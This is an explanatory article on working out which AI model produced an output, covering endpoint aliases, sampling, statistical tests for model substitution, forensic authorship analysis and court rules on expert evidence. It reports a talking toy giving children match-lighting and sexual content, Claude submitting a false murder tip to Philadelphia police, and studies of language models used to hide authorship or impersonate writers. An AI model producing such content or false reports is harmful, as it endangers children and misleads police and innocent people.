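# Verifying which AI model produced an output

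## What it means to say which model produced an output

Model attribution means finding out which AI model produced a text, answer or action. It is needed because most people and firms that use a large language model, a program that generates text, don't have their own copy. They send requests to a provider, often through resellers or other intermediaries, and the provider runs the model and returns an answer. The customer usually sees only the name on the service and the text it returns. Attribution methods come from forensic linguistics, statistics, cryptography and record-keeping.

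Statements from a product's seller and a model's developer can leave it unclear which model the product uses. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, gave advice on finding and lighting matches and would talk at length about sex. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, then suspended FoloToy's access to them. In 2026 FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* offers possible explanations: FoloToy might be lying about the model, might have opened a new account under another name, or might be running one of the models whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone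 to use.

PIRG's tests of the bear, which led to the original complaint, used more than one model, and Futurism reported that it was unclear which one the toy ran by default. According to Futurism, the sexual material came up in tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and step-by-step instructions for lighting matches came up in tests with a model from Mistral, a rival developer. So some of the answers that led OpenAI to suspend FoloToy may not have come from an OpenAI model.

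### Levels of identity

People who ask which model produced an output may want to know different things. The broadest question is whether a machine wrote the text at all. A narrower question is which family the model belongs to. A family is a lineage of models with shared ancestry, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen. A still narrower question is which checkpoint produced the text. A checkpoint, or "version" in the strict sense, is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.

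A checkpoint runs under a configuration, which includes the system prompt (instructions that a provider or deployer places before the user's message), the quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run) and the setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. The same weights can act as a polite tutor under one system prompt and a teddy bear under another. Customers reach the model through an endpoint, an address where a provider serves a model under a given name. Bruckner (2026) notes in *One Token Is Enough* that many endpoint names can lead to the same checkpoint, such as a dated name, a "latest" name, a free tier and a variant with reasoning switched on.

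An attribution can be correct without being specific enough to name the exact model. On 20 August 2026, an anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) describes measurements that by 23 August pointed to GLM-5.3, a line of models from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Three days later, the official announcement named the model as GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi had identified the family and line correctly and had made no claim about the variant. Asking the model would not have been a reliable alternative. Users tried about 300 times to get Ox Alpha to reveal its identity and got no credible answer, and locally run models from the same family have misidentified themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model.

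Who is responsible for an output is a separate question from which model produced it, and a court can sometimes settle the first without knowing the model. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) explains that the court treated them as Google's own statements because Google built the system and offered it to users. That reasoning doesn't depend on which checkpoint produced the summaries. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) counts two German courts that now take this view. The toy is a harder case, because one firm sells the product and another may have supplied the model. OpenAI says that toymakers who build on its models must keep children safe. An investigator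 who knew the model would at least know which supplier to question.

### Names that move

A model name in a log is often only a pointer, and the provider can change which checkpoint it points to. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new snapshots behind the name "chat-latest" on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. Two transcripts with that label, one from 1 June and one from 1 November, therefore come from different checkpoints, with three changes in between. A name with a version number can also be re-pointed. OpenAI released "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" on 3 March 2026 and re-pointed it thirteen days later.

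Naming conventions differ between providers and even within one, so a name alone doesn't show whether it refers to a fixed model. Google Cloud has offered "gemini-2.0-flash" as an alias for the newest stable release. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the most recent dated snapshot, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot, because the naming scheme changed between the two.

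When a customer of OpenRouter sends a request to an alias such as "~anthropic/claude-opus-latest", the response names the specific model that served it. A customer who saves that name with the request can later tell which release answered, provided that OpenRouter reports it truthfully. The configuration can also change when the alias moves to a new model. For example, if the newest model cannot switch its reasoning off, OpenRouter turns a request for no reasoning into a request for the lowest level available.

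A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for each model ID but may change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, which occasionally alters behaviour slightly. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, without changing the models' names, and recommended that customers who use image inputs rerun their evaluations. A customer who noticed a difference the next day would probably have been wrong to conclude that OpenAI had swapped the model.

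### Why one model gives many answers

A language model does not store a reply to each question. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

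p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

Bruckner asked 165 models questions with one-word answers, including a request to name a random number between 1 and 100. In 30 tries at temperature 1, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. GPT-4o divided its answers among 42, 37 and 57, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. A single answer of 42 could therefore have come from Qwen3-Max or GPT-4o. The models differ in their distribution of answers, which can be seen only by asking the same question repeatedly.

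Setting the temperature to 0 does not fully remove the variation. When Bruckner repeated each question at that setting, a model served by one provider gave the same answer every time in 90.4% of cases, and in 84.5% when different providers of the same model were pooled. Some services, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, do not let users set the temperature. GPT-6 Astra also reports no log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens). Even where temperature 0 is available, the resulting "greedy" answers are limited evidence for comparing models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that these answers reveal only whether two models share the same top choice at each step, while most users receive sampled text.

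### Identification, verification and change detection

Identification means choosing which of several candidate models produced an output. In a closed-set problem, the investigator knows that the true source is on the list, so the method only has to pick the best match. In an open-set problem, the source may not be on the list, so the method must also be able to return no attribution. Real disputes are nearly always open-set, because new models appear every month and anyone can modify a published one. Even the best match on the list may be poor, so Xi's protocol treats "cannot attribute" as a valid result.

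Verification tests a single claim, either that an endpoint serves the model it names or that a particular model wrote a given text. The usual procedure compares the outputs in question with a reference sample, a set of outputs from a trusted copy of the claimed model, and rejects the claim if the two differ by more than a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold catches more substitutes but also wrongly flags more honest services. The equal error rate, a common summary of a test's accuracy, is the error rate at the threshold where the rate of wrongly flagged honest services equals the rate of missed substitutes.

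The same data can serve one task much better than another. Bruckner could correctly name a model's family from one-word answers 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. Verification using the same answers had an equal error rate of 7.3%. The tasks are not directly comparable, but the gap is expected because checking one name is easier than finding the right one among nineteen family labels. However, a failed verification does not identify the substitute.

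Change detection tests only whether a service behaves as it did before. Gao and colleagues treat it as the same statistical problem as verification. An auditor collects outputs from two sources and tests the hypothesis that both follow one distribution. One source is the current service. The other is a trusted copy of the model's weights for verification, or the same service at an earlier date for change detection. Auditors can therefore detect changes in closed models, whose weights no outsider holds, but a service that has run the wrong model since its first day will pass.

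### What the investigator can reach

Sometimes an investigator has only a finished text, such as a student's essay or a threatening letter in a court case. Nobody knows the prompt, the settings or how much a person edited the text, and the investigator cannot ask for another sample. Identifying the model then depends on traces in the wording or on a signal that the provider embedded when the model generated the text.

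A live endpoint is much better because the investigator can choose the questions, repeat them hundreds of times and compare the answers with a reference. PIRG was roughly in this position with the bear, although a toy adds its own system prompt and speech software between the questioner and the model. However, the endpoint may have changed since the harmful answer, as the history of "chat-latest" shows, so tests run in December are evidence only about the endpoint as it was in December.

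A provider's records can show directly which model produced an output. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, as reported in Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*. After such an admission, nobody has to infer the model from the tip's wording. A provider's denial is weaker evidence. OpenAI can check the accounts it knows belong to FoloToy, but a statement that those are closed does little to rule out an account under another name, and nothing to rule out a published model running on computers OpenAI doesn't control.

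### From evidence to odds

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one source over another:

LR = P(evidence | source A) / P(evidence | source B).

Suppose GPT-4o answers 42 to the number question a third of the time. One "42" is three times as probable from Qwen3-Max, which always gave that answer, as from GPT-4o. Four in a row from independent requests are 81 times as probable (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). A single "37" would be strong evidence for GPT-4o, but it would not completely rule out Qwen3-Max, because a model that gave another number one time in ten would still produce thirty straight 42s about 4% of the time.

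Long texts can in principle give enormous likelihood ratios. If every token in a passage had probability 0.8 under one model and 0.7 under another, the ratio would be only about 1.14 per token but about 630,000 over a hundred tokens. Calculating it requires the probabilities from both models, the original prompt and an unedited text, and an investigator with only a finished document rarely has all of these. Even a huge ratio doesn't rule out a third model that nobody considered.

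To get from the ratio to a conclusion, one needs to know how plausible each source was beforehand. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

Suppose that a marketplace has 1,000 endpoints and 50 of them practise model substitution, serving a different model from the one they name. Suppose also that a test misses 5% of those 50 endpoints and has a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning it flags 5% of the honest endpoints.

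| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Honest | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

The test catches about 48 substitutions and also flags about 48 honest endpoints, so only half of its flags are correct. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The prior odds of substitution are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, and a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so multiplying them gives even odds. A pass is much more reliable here, since 99.7% of the endpoints that pass are honest.

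The same test's flags are more reliable when substitution is more common. If a third of the endpoints were substituted, about nine in ten flags would be correct. That share is not implausible, since Gao and colleagues found 11 of 31 commercial endpoints deviating from the published weights in 2024, although deviation includes quantization and faulty settings as well as outright swaps. At the lower base rate, an auditor would need a likelihood ratio of 361 for 19 in 20 flags to be correct. With the same detection rate, the test could wrongly flag only about one honest endpoint in 380.

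Running the test again and getting a second flag would raise the odds from even to 19 to 1, but only if the errors are independent, and often they are not. If a provider's approved quantization or an unusual caching layer caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause a second. Error rates also depend on measurement conditions. Bruckner's 7.3% came from comparing two halves of one model's answers, gathered through the same mix of providers. The method separated true claims from false ones less well when the reference came from a different provider.

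### Who needs the answer, and for what

A deployer, meaning a firm that builds a product on someone else's model, mostly needs early warning that the model has changed, so it can rerun its own tests before customers notice. The firm may tolerate half of the warnings being wrong, because a false alarm wastes only an afternoon.

An auditor must be able to defend a finding against the company named in it, which requires saved outputs, dates, a stated level of identity and a method others can repeat. Xi also recommends that auditors of anonymous models publish a cryptographic hash of their conclusions (a short code that commits them to a text without revealing it) before the model's identity becomes public, so that nobody can suspect them of changing their conclusions afterwards.

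Regulators look at whole markets, where the base-rate problem is worst. A list of 95 suspects, half of them innocent, justifies an investigation but not fines. Regulators may also want something simpler than a test, such as a duty to disclose which model is in use. RJ Cross of PIRG told Landymore that there is a public interest in people being able to know which AI models they are interacting with. A duty to disclose would serve that interest if someone could check the disclosures.

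A court decides a single case, so it cannot average its errors over many endpoints. Admissibility aside, it needs to know which alternatives the expert compared and how often the method errs when the true source is not among them. In the FoloToy dispute, the relevant question might be whether the output came from GPT-5.1, accessed through a disguised account, or from an open-weight OpenAI model running on FoloToy's own servers. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family tend to produce similar distributions of text, so a method that easily distinguishes OpenAI's models from Mistral's could still be of little use there.

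## Attributing human writing, and the effect of disguise

Courts and scholars disputed who wrote letters, wills and confessions long before language models existed. The methods linguists developed for those disputes rest on the idea of an idiolect, one person's own version of a language. The British forensic linguist Malcolm Coulthard held that every native speaker has an idiolect and that it shows in which wording a writer chooses when several would do. Ainsworth and Juola (2019), in *Who Wrote This?*, accept the idea but add that nobody can prove idiolects are unique, because doing so would require analysing the language of everyone alive.

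Many cases only require the analyst to tell a few candidates apart, such as the three people who had access to the computer that sent a threatening email. Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, calls this pairwise distinctiveness. He uses "population-level distinctiveness" for the much stronger claim that some set of features distinguishes one author from everybody else. Open-set cases depend on the stronger claim, which has less evidence to support it.

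Analysts have used two methods to identify who wrote a text. In forensic stylistics, a trained linguist looks in each case for whatever features might identify the author. In stylometry, researchers choose measurable features beforehand, test them on texts by known authors, and usually count them by computer.

### What a linguist compares

A linguist begins by reading the questioned document and noting everything the writer could have done differently, such as spelling, punctuation, word choice, grammar and ways of opening or closing. The linguist then reads each candidate's known writings in the same way. Some linguists work in the opposite order, so that the questioned text does not steer what they notice. For each shared habit, the linguist checks whether the candidate keeps to it across the known texts and how unusual it is among other writers. Linguists sometimes search a corpus, a large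 collection of texts, to find out how unusual a habit is. The result is an opinion, usually not expressed as a number.

Selznick (2024), in *Forensic Linguistics*, analyzes a ransom note from the Lindbergh baby kidnapping of the 1930s. The writer spelled "money" as "Mony", capitalized like a German noun, wrote "anyding" for "anything" and "gut" for "good", and put the dollar sign after the amount. These features suggest a German speaker. They would fit many immigrants, however, so they help profile the writer but don't establish the writer's identity.

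Robert Leonard, an American forensic linguist, could use more individual habits when he compared an anonymous letter with one whose author was known. Both letters contained "can't" and "cannot", but neither shortened "I am" to "I'm". Both also repeated a verb in consecutive sentences for ironic effect. The suspect confessed when police confronted him with the analysis, which supports the attribution in that case but doesn't provide an error rate for the method.

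The most famous comparison concerns the Unabomber, whose bombs killed and maimed people in the United States. After two newspapers published his anonymous manifesto in 1995, relatives of Theodore Kaczynski, a former academic, recognised its themes and style and handed over his letters. James Fitzgerald of the FBI drew up more than 600 comparisons between the letters and the manifesto. The best-known match is a proverb that most English speakers phrase as "you can't have your cake and eat it too". The manifesto and one of Kaczynski's letters both used the older order, "eat your cake and have it too". A linguist would count that as strong evidence because so few people write it, but it doesn't identify a single author, since anyone who grew up with the older form might use it.

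Ordinary words can also be informative in combination. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, recounts that Coulthard and colleagues found twelve words and phrases, among them "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", that together linked the manifesto to Kaczynski's writings alone. If each appeared in one comparable document in three, independently of the others, all twelve would appear together in only one document in about 531,000. But they are surely not independent, because a person writing a long argument in an academic style will tend to use several of them, so the combination must be far more common than that.

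Fitzgerald claimed no expertise in linguistics at the time, and his list included passages that were only "somewhat similar", which Grant thinks most linguists would have left out. Robin Lakoff, a linguist working for the defence, argued that the shared choices were too weak to justify searching Kaczynski's cabin. The judge disagreed, and the search turned up bomb-making materials. This confirms the attribution but does not show how many equally long lists of similarities would point to the wrong person.

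### What a computer counts

Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace set the pattern for stylometry in 1964 with a study of the *Federalist Papers*, American political essays from the 1780s, some of disputed authorship. They counted function words, which are grammatical words such as "of", "by" and "which". Function words vary much less with topic than nouns and verbs do, and writers have little conscious control over how often they use them.

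José Binongo applied the same reasoning to *The Royal Book of Oz*, which appeared under L. Frank Baum's name after his death. Binongo compared the rates of the 50 most common words in books by Baum and by Ruth Plumly Thompson, the writer hired to continue the series. Baum used "but", "so", "very" and "which" much more often than Thompson, who preferred words like "up", "back" and "over". The word rates in the disputed book were much closer to Thompson's. This was a favourable case because there were two candidates and whole books to count.

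Burrows's Delta, one of the most influential measures, turns such counts into a distance. For each common word, the analyst takes its rate in a text, subtracts the average rate across a collection of texts and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a score z. The distance between a questioned text Q and a candidate A over n words is

Δ(Q, A) = (1/n) Σ_i |z_i(Q) − z_i(A)|.

Suppose the questioned text's rate for "which" is 2 standard deviations above average, candidate A's is 1.5 above and candidate B's is 0.5 below. The word then adds 0.5 to the sum for A and 2.5 to the sum for B. The candidate with the smallest average distance is the best match. In an open-set case, that match may still be wrong. Grant points out that there is no principled threshold for how similar two texts' styles must be to conclude that they share an author.

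Another common feature is the character n-gram, a run of n consecutive characters, including spaces and punctuation. Counting all these runs captures word endings, spelling habits and punctuation without anyone having to decide which matter. However, many of the runs mean nothing to a reader. An expert can explain to a jury that one suspect omits "that" and another keeps it, but would struggle to explain why a difference in the frequency of "es" should matter.

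Programs can also tag each word with its part of speech and count grammatical patterns. Chaski (2013) warns in *Best Practices and Admissibility of Forensic Author Identification* that standard tagging software works well on newspaper prose but often fails on the ungrammatical writing found in real cases. Uncorrected tagging errors carry into the attribution.

An objective measure can still fail to identify authors. In the early 1990s, defence teams in Britain and Ireland used a technique called CUSUM, which plotted two running totals through a text, typically sentence length and the number of two- and three-letter words. Its users took divergence between the lines as a sign of a second author. The technique helped overturn a conviction before at least five published studies found it seriously flawed. Researchers easily produced false attributions with it, and the apparent effects disappeared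 when they used statistical tests instead of inspecting the graph by eye.

### From counts to likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio, unlike a distance or a list of shared habits alone, shows how strongly the evidence favours a candidate. An analyst can calculate one only after deciding who else might have written the text.

Take the choice between "I know you hate me" and "I know that you hate me". Suppose a suspect leaves out "that" 80% of the time, and the questioned text leaves it out in eight places out of ten. If the choices are independent and other writers omit it half the time, the ratio is

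(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / (0.5⁸ × 0.5²) ≈ 6.9.

Now suppose the text is a casual message, and people omit "that" 75% of the time in such messages. The ratio falls to about 1.07, which is practically no evidence. The first calculation used the wrong comparison population, which made a habit common in casual messages look distinctive of the suspect.

Coulthard showed the value of comparing a text with the right population when he examined the confession of Derek Bentley, whose conviction an English court quashed in 1998. Police officers had sworn that the statement was in Bentley's own words, but it contained the word order "I then", as in "I then went". Ordinary speakers preferred "then I" in a 1.5-million-word corpus of spoken English, whereas "I then" was typical of police statements. This was strong evidence against the officers' account, though it did not identify an individual author.

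Modern systems compute the ratio in more than one way. LambdaG, a method that Nini and colleagues presented in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), first replaces nouns, verbs and other topic words with grammatical labels. It then builds one statistical model of the candidate's grammar and further models from a reference population. For each token t in the questioned text, a program compares the probabilities under the two kinds of model and adds up the logarithms:

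λ = Σ_t log [ P(t | candidate's model) / P(t | reference model) ].

A positive total favours the candidate. Other methods produce only a similarity score s, which analysts convert to a likelihood ratio by fitting a line, log LR = a + b·s, to pairs of texts whose authorship they know. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, calibrated six methods in this way, including LambdaG. The conversion depends on the pairs used to fit the line, so a line fitted to long emails may give badly misleading ratios for text messages.

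Few analysts work this way. Grant knew of no casework on written texts in which an expert had reported a numerical likelihood ratio, although Shunichi Ishihara's experiments had shown it was possible.

### How accuracy changes with the case

For a long time researchers tested their preferred measures on different texts, so nobody could say which measure was better. Jack Grieve's *Quantitative Authorship Attribution* (2007) compared 39 types of measurement on a single dataset and concluded that combining many of them was more accurate than using one. Short character sequences and the distribution of words and punctuation did well. Average word length and sentence length had little predictive power, although the use of word length was suggested as early as the nineteenth century. Juola has observed that most people use words of about average length, and that the same person uses longer words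 in a scientific article than in a letter to a cousin.

Since then the PAN competitions, run by academics, have given competing teams the same problems and checked their answers against the correct ones. In 2015 the verification task had 1,265 problems, with documents averaging 641 words. The best system on English texts had an AUC of 0.811, which means it would score a same-author pair above a different-author pair about 81% of the time. On a related measure that gives some credit for leaving hard problems unanswered, it scored 0.757. Results this accurate are useful to an investigator looking for leads, but they would be poor grounds for a conviction.

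Real cases often involve less text than that. Grieve and other researchers have suggested that standard methods work poorly on texts under 500 words, but the criminal texts that Germany's federal police examined between 2002 and 2005 averaged 248 words, and most had fewer than 200. Although one text message reveals little, a suspect may have sent thousands, and these known writings can make up for some of the shortage.

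The number of candidates matters just as much. In experiments that Grant describes, Kredens and colleagues took one author's posts on an internet forum and searched the whole forum for other posts by the same person. They counted how often that author's posts appeared in the top thirty results.

| Authors searched | Starting from one post | Starting from fifty posts |
|---|---|---|
| 114,000 | 47.9% | 89.7% |
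| 588,000 | 19.2% | 45.1% |

The two rows come from different forums, so the number of authors may not explain the whole gap. Even so, finding the right person in the top thirty nearly half the time, from a single post and among 114,000 authors, is impressive. But it doesn't identify the author, since at least 29 of the thirty results could be innocent people. In a separate experiment with three posts and 100,000 bloggers, Narayanan and colleagues ranked the right author first 20% of the time.

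Changes of genre make attribution harder because people write differently in emails, diaries and suicide notes, and an investigator rarely has another suicide note by the same person for comparison. Differences caused by the keyboard can also be mistaken for style. Chaski describes a case in which typed documents had "don;t" and handwritten ones had "don't". Fitzgerald, again the analyst, treated the odd form as a unique marker of style. Chaski attributed it to a novice typist who had failed to press the shift key, which the typewriter required for an apostrophe.

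Accuracy also depends on the language. When Juola, Mikros and colleagues had the same people write on the same topics in English and Greek, attribution was significantly more accurate in English. An error rate measured for one language, genre and length of text therefore may not hold for another.

### Validating the method for the case

Chaski criticizes practitioners of forensic stylistics for offering case reports and descriptions of their method instead of error rates. She wants researchers to develop and test methods outside litigation, on texts whose authors they have verified, and on the short, messy, unedited writing found in real disputes. She also wants testing to establish how much text and how many features a method needs. She doesn't accept experience with many cases as a substitute for testing, because it shows only that the expert has been hired often.

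Lawrence Solan, a lawyer and linguist, illustrated the problem with two imaginary experts. Lucy uses an algorithm that gives the right answer in 88% of tests. Lacy relies on 36 style markers and her training, and has never tested her accuracy. Lacy may be more accurate than Lucy, especially if she accepts only easy cases, or she may be much worse, and a jury can't tell which. Ainsworth and Juola favor tested methods, and even present authorship analysis, with PAN's shared benchmarks, as a model for other forensic sciences.

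Tests of attribution methods can also mislead, depending on whose writing they use. Grant and Baker raised this problem in reply to tests of authorship features that Chaski published in 2001. A method that succeeds on people with similar backgrounds has passed a hard test, but it may not work on anyone else. A broad sample may make success too easy, since word lengths might separate Dickens from Shakespeare but fail to separate two colleagues from the same office.

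Grant proposes validating protocols for particular kinds of case question, instead of certifying "stylometry" or an individual expert in general. A protocol specifies in advance how to make each decision, from judging whether the case is suitable to choosing features and wording the conclusion. One protocol might cover short messages with a handful of candidate authors, and another might cover emails of 50 to 250 words. Several analysts would test each protocol on cases with known answers to estimate the error rate for that kind of problem.

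In the live case, the analyst would then check that the chosen features separate these particular candidates. Grant recommends starting with the known writings and holding some of them back. The analyst fixes the list of distinguishing features, then tests it on the held-back texts before opening the questioned document. A second person, the case manager, deals with the police or lawyers and keeps details of the crime from the analyst as far as possible. This is harder than with fingerprints, because the text of a threatening letter itself reveals some of those details.

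Grant does not think PAN can replace this work. Its tasks reward correct classification of texts that are mostly unlike forensic ones, and they do not require likelihood ratios. He considers both faults fixable. He is equally critical of his own early casework. In 2004 he helped London's anti-terrorism police attribute a document to a suspect, Dhiren Barot, in under two days. He now believes he had compromised the analysis before it began, because the features had not been validated and he knew exactly what the police hoped to hear.

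Grant's proposal would be laborious to carry out. Each protocol needs its own body of realistic texts with verified authors, and many cases would fail the initial check for lack of material. A general accuracy figure does not solve that problem and can hide it. Grant cites a voice-comparison case in which the system performed markedly worse under the conditions of the case than the figures given to the court had suggested.

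Some texts have no single author. In a dispute over the oil company Yukos, Chaski concluded that an assistant to the arbitrators had written more than half the sections of their award. Coulthard and Grant objected that her analysis assumed one author per section, when several people typically work on a legal judgment, and a Dutch appeal court largely agreed. A letter that someone drafts with a language model and then edits presents the same difficulty.

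### Hiding an author and framing another

The results so far come mostly from people who were not trying to deceive an analyst. A writer who is trying to deceive may want to hide their authorship or to frame someone else by imitating their writing. The difference matters a great deal when judging how well a method resists disguise. With forty candidates, a writer who wants to hide succeeds if the analyst picks any of the other thirty-nine, while a writer who wants to frame a particular person succeeds only if the analyst picks that person.

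Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt asked people to disguise their own writing style and to imitate another writer's. According to *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026), their 2012 results showed that people could evade authorship classifiers and, to a lesser degree, imitate someone else.

One murder case shows how imitating someone's writing by hand can fail. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie, then sent emails in her name to family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but the linguists on the case saw that he put them in different grammatical positions. Grant and MacLeod suggest that the way a writer organises a conversation or a text may also give away someone who has changed only surface features.

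Language models make both kinds of disguise easy to attempt, but the evidence on how well they work conflicts. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which openly available models attacked modern verification systems. Hiding the author was again easier, succeeding up to 92% of the time, compared with up to 78% for impersonating someone else. These maximum rates describe the worst case for a verifier, not a typical attempt.

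Zeng and Nini obtained nearly the opposite result for impersonation. They had GPT-4o rewrite one person's text in the style of another person, the target, using samples of the target's writing. The targets came from collections of work emails, text messages and tweets, and the instructions ranged from one sentence to an elaborate procedure. They then used six verification methods to test whether the target had written the result. The great majority of the likelihood ratios favored the conclusion that the target had not, most strongly for tweets and least strongly for emails. No type of instruction was consistently more effective. One neural system, AdHominem, gave scores near zero, so its results were mostly inconclusive rather than wrong.

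Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. On the emails, a neural system called LUAR rejected imitations at a rate 69% higher, in relative terms, than genuine texts by other employees. Since no rejection rate can exceed 100%, LUAR must have correctly rejected at most about 59% of those genuine texts. It therefore wrongly attributed at least four in ten of them to a colleague of the person who wrote them.

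Zeng and Nini found a likely reason. GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the targets' own writing, whereas people return to the same phrases. LUAR and a similar system, STAR, may therefore have detected signs of machine writing rather than the absence of the target's style. This could help expose a disguise, but it could also lead a system to reject a genuine email that the real author drafted with a model's help.

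The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. The 2025 attacks were more strategic, and the reported rates are the best they achieved. Zeng and Nini deliberately tested what an unskilled person could do by prompting, and left out models trained further on the target's writing. They also used only one source text for each collection, so their results give little evidence of how subject matter affects success. GPT-4o is also several generations old as of late 2026.

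Other work from 2025, which Mikros reviews, also found that imitations remained distinguishable from the originals. O'Sullivan used Burrows's Delta to compare people's creative writing with language models' imitations, and the two fell into separate groups. In Mikros's own experiment, GPT-4o's imitations of each literary author clustered together but apart from that author's genuine texts. The gap may be closing, since Zaitsu and colleagues found that Japanese text from OpenAI's later o1 model was closer to human writing than text from GPT-4o.

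None of the impersonation results shows that an analyst could still identify the person who ordered the imitation. If Jamie orders an imitation of Debbie's writing, a verifier that correctly reports that Debbie didn't write it protects her from a false attribution but doesn't identify Jamie as the person responsible.

### Privacy and the case for disguise

Some people who hide their writing style have done nothing wrong. Authorship analysis can expose a whistle-blower or a political activist as readily as a blackmailer, and because it can search across 100,000 authors, an investigator no longer needs to start with a suspect. In 2018 an anonymous senior official in the Trump administration published an article in the *New York Times* about working against parts of the president's agenda. A news organisation asked Juola whether he would try to identify the writer. The official would probably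 have lost their job if identified, and someone wrongly named might have lost theirs too.

Grant regards nearly every authorship analysis as an intrusion on privacy that needs justifying. Drawing on the philosopher Nathan's work on undercover policing, he suggests that a person who sends anonymous abuse is responsible for the intrusion that follows, but that the analyst is responsible if the target is a novelist who simply prefers a pseudonym. Disguise software works regardless of why a writer wants to stay anonymous, so a stalker can use the same program that protects a dissident.

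An asylum seeker once said he had used a pseudonym to write articles criticising a foreign government. His claim to be in danger at home depended on showing that he was the author, so Juola analysed the articles for him. He was eventually granted asylum.

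## How courts have treated authorship and AI-detection evidence

In American jury trials, a judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert's opinion about who wrote a text. Judges have ruled on linguists' evidence about authorship since 1982. Those rulings are the closest guide to how courts might treat an expert who names an AI model, although the comparison is loose in places because the newer methods for identifying models differ so much from linguistics.

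### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision of a federal appeals court. Under *Frye*, a judge admits scientific evidence only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts the expert's methods. Selznick lists Illinois, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington among the states that still use this test. A new technique can fail the test simply because few scientists have had time to examine it.

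In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave federal judges a broader set of considerations, which most states have since adopted in some form:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control its use, and whether practitioners keep to them
- whether the relevant scientists widely accept it

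Lower courts then disagreed about whether *Daubert* covered experts who are not scientists. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court held that judges must check the reliability of every expert but may choose the factors that suit the field. An error rate would make little sense for an accountant explaining accounting principles. For expertise gained through experience, the Court gave the example of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. A judge could ask whether others in the field would accept the tester's training.

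Rule-makers wrote both decisions into Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence in 2000. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, and the testimony must rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. Since 2023 the rule has stated explicitly that the party offering the expert must show that these requirements are more likely than not met. The requirement to apply the method reliably to the case could matter a great deal for model attribution, because success on hundreds of fresh answers from a live endpoint is little evidence that a method is accurate on a single letter that someone edited before posting it.

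### Authentication and reliability

Rule 901 covers authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. The standard is low, since the judge only has to find that a reasonable jury could believe the item is genuine. Under Rule 902(13), a party can authenticate computer output with a written certificate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, stresses that such a certificate doesn't establish that the output is reliable.

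Suppose an investigator records a talking toy's answers and runs a program that attributes them to GPT-4o. A certificate could establish that the program produced the printout on a certain day, but not that the attribution was correct. An expert who relied on the printout to name the model would have to satisfy Rule 702.

### The authorship cases

In *United States v. Clifford* (1982), a federal trial judge excluded an early computational analysis of disputed writing because the method was "insufficiently advanced" to be trustworthy. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1983 and let the jury consider similarities between the known and questioned documents.

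*United States v. Van Wyk* (2000) produced a compromise that later courts have copied. The judge barred the prosecution's expert, an FBI profiler experienced in analysing texts, from giving his conclusion about who wrote the questioned documents, because his method had no scientific grounding and could not definitively establish identity. The expert could still point out similarities to the known writings and tell the jury how common or rare he had found each writing habit to be.

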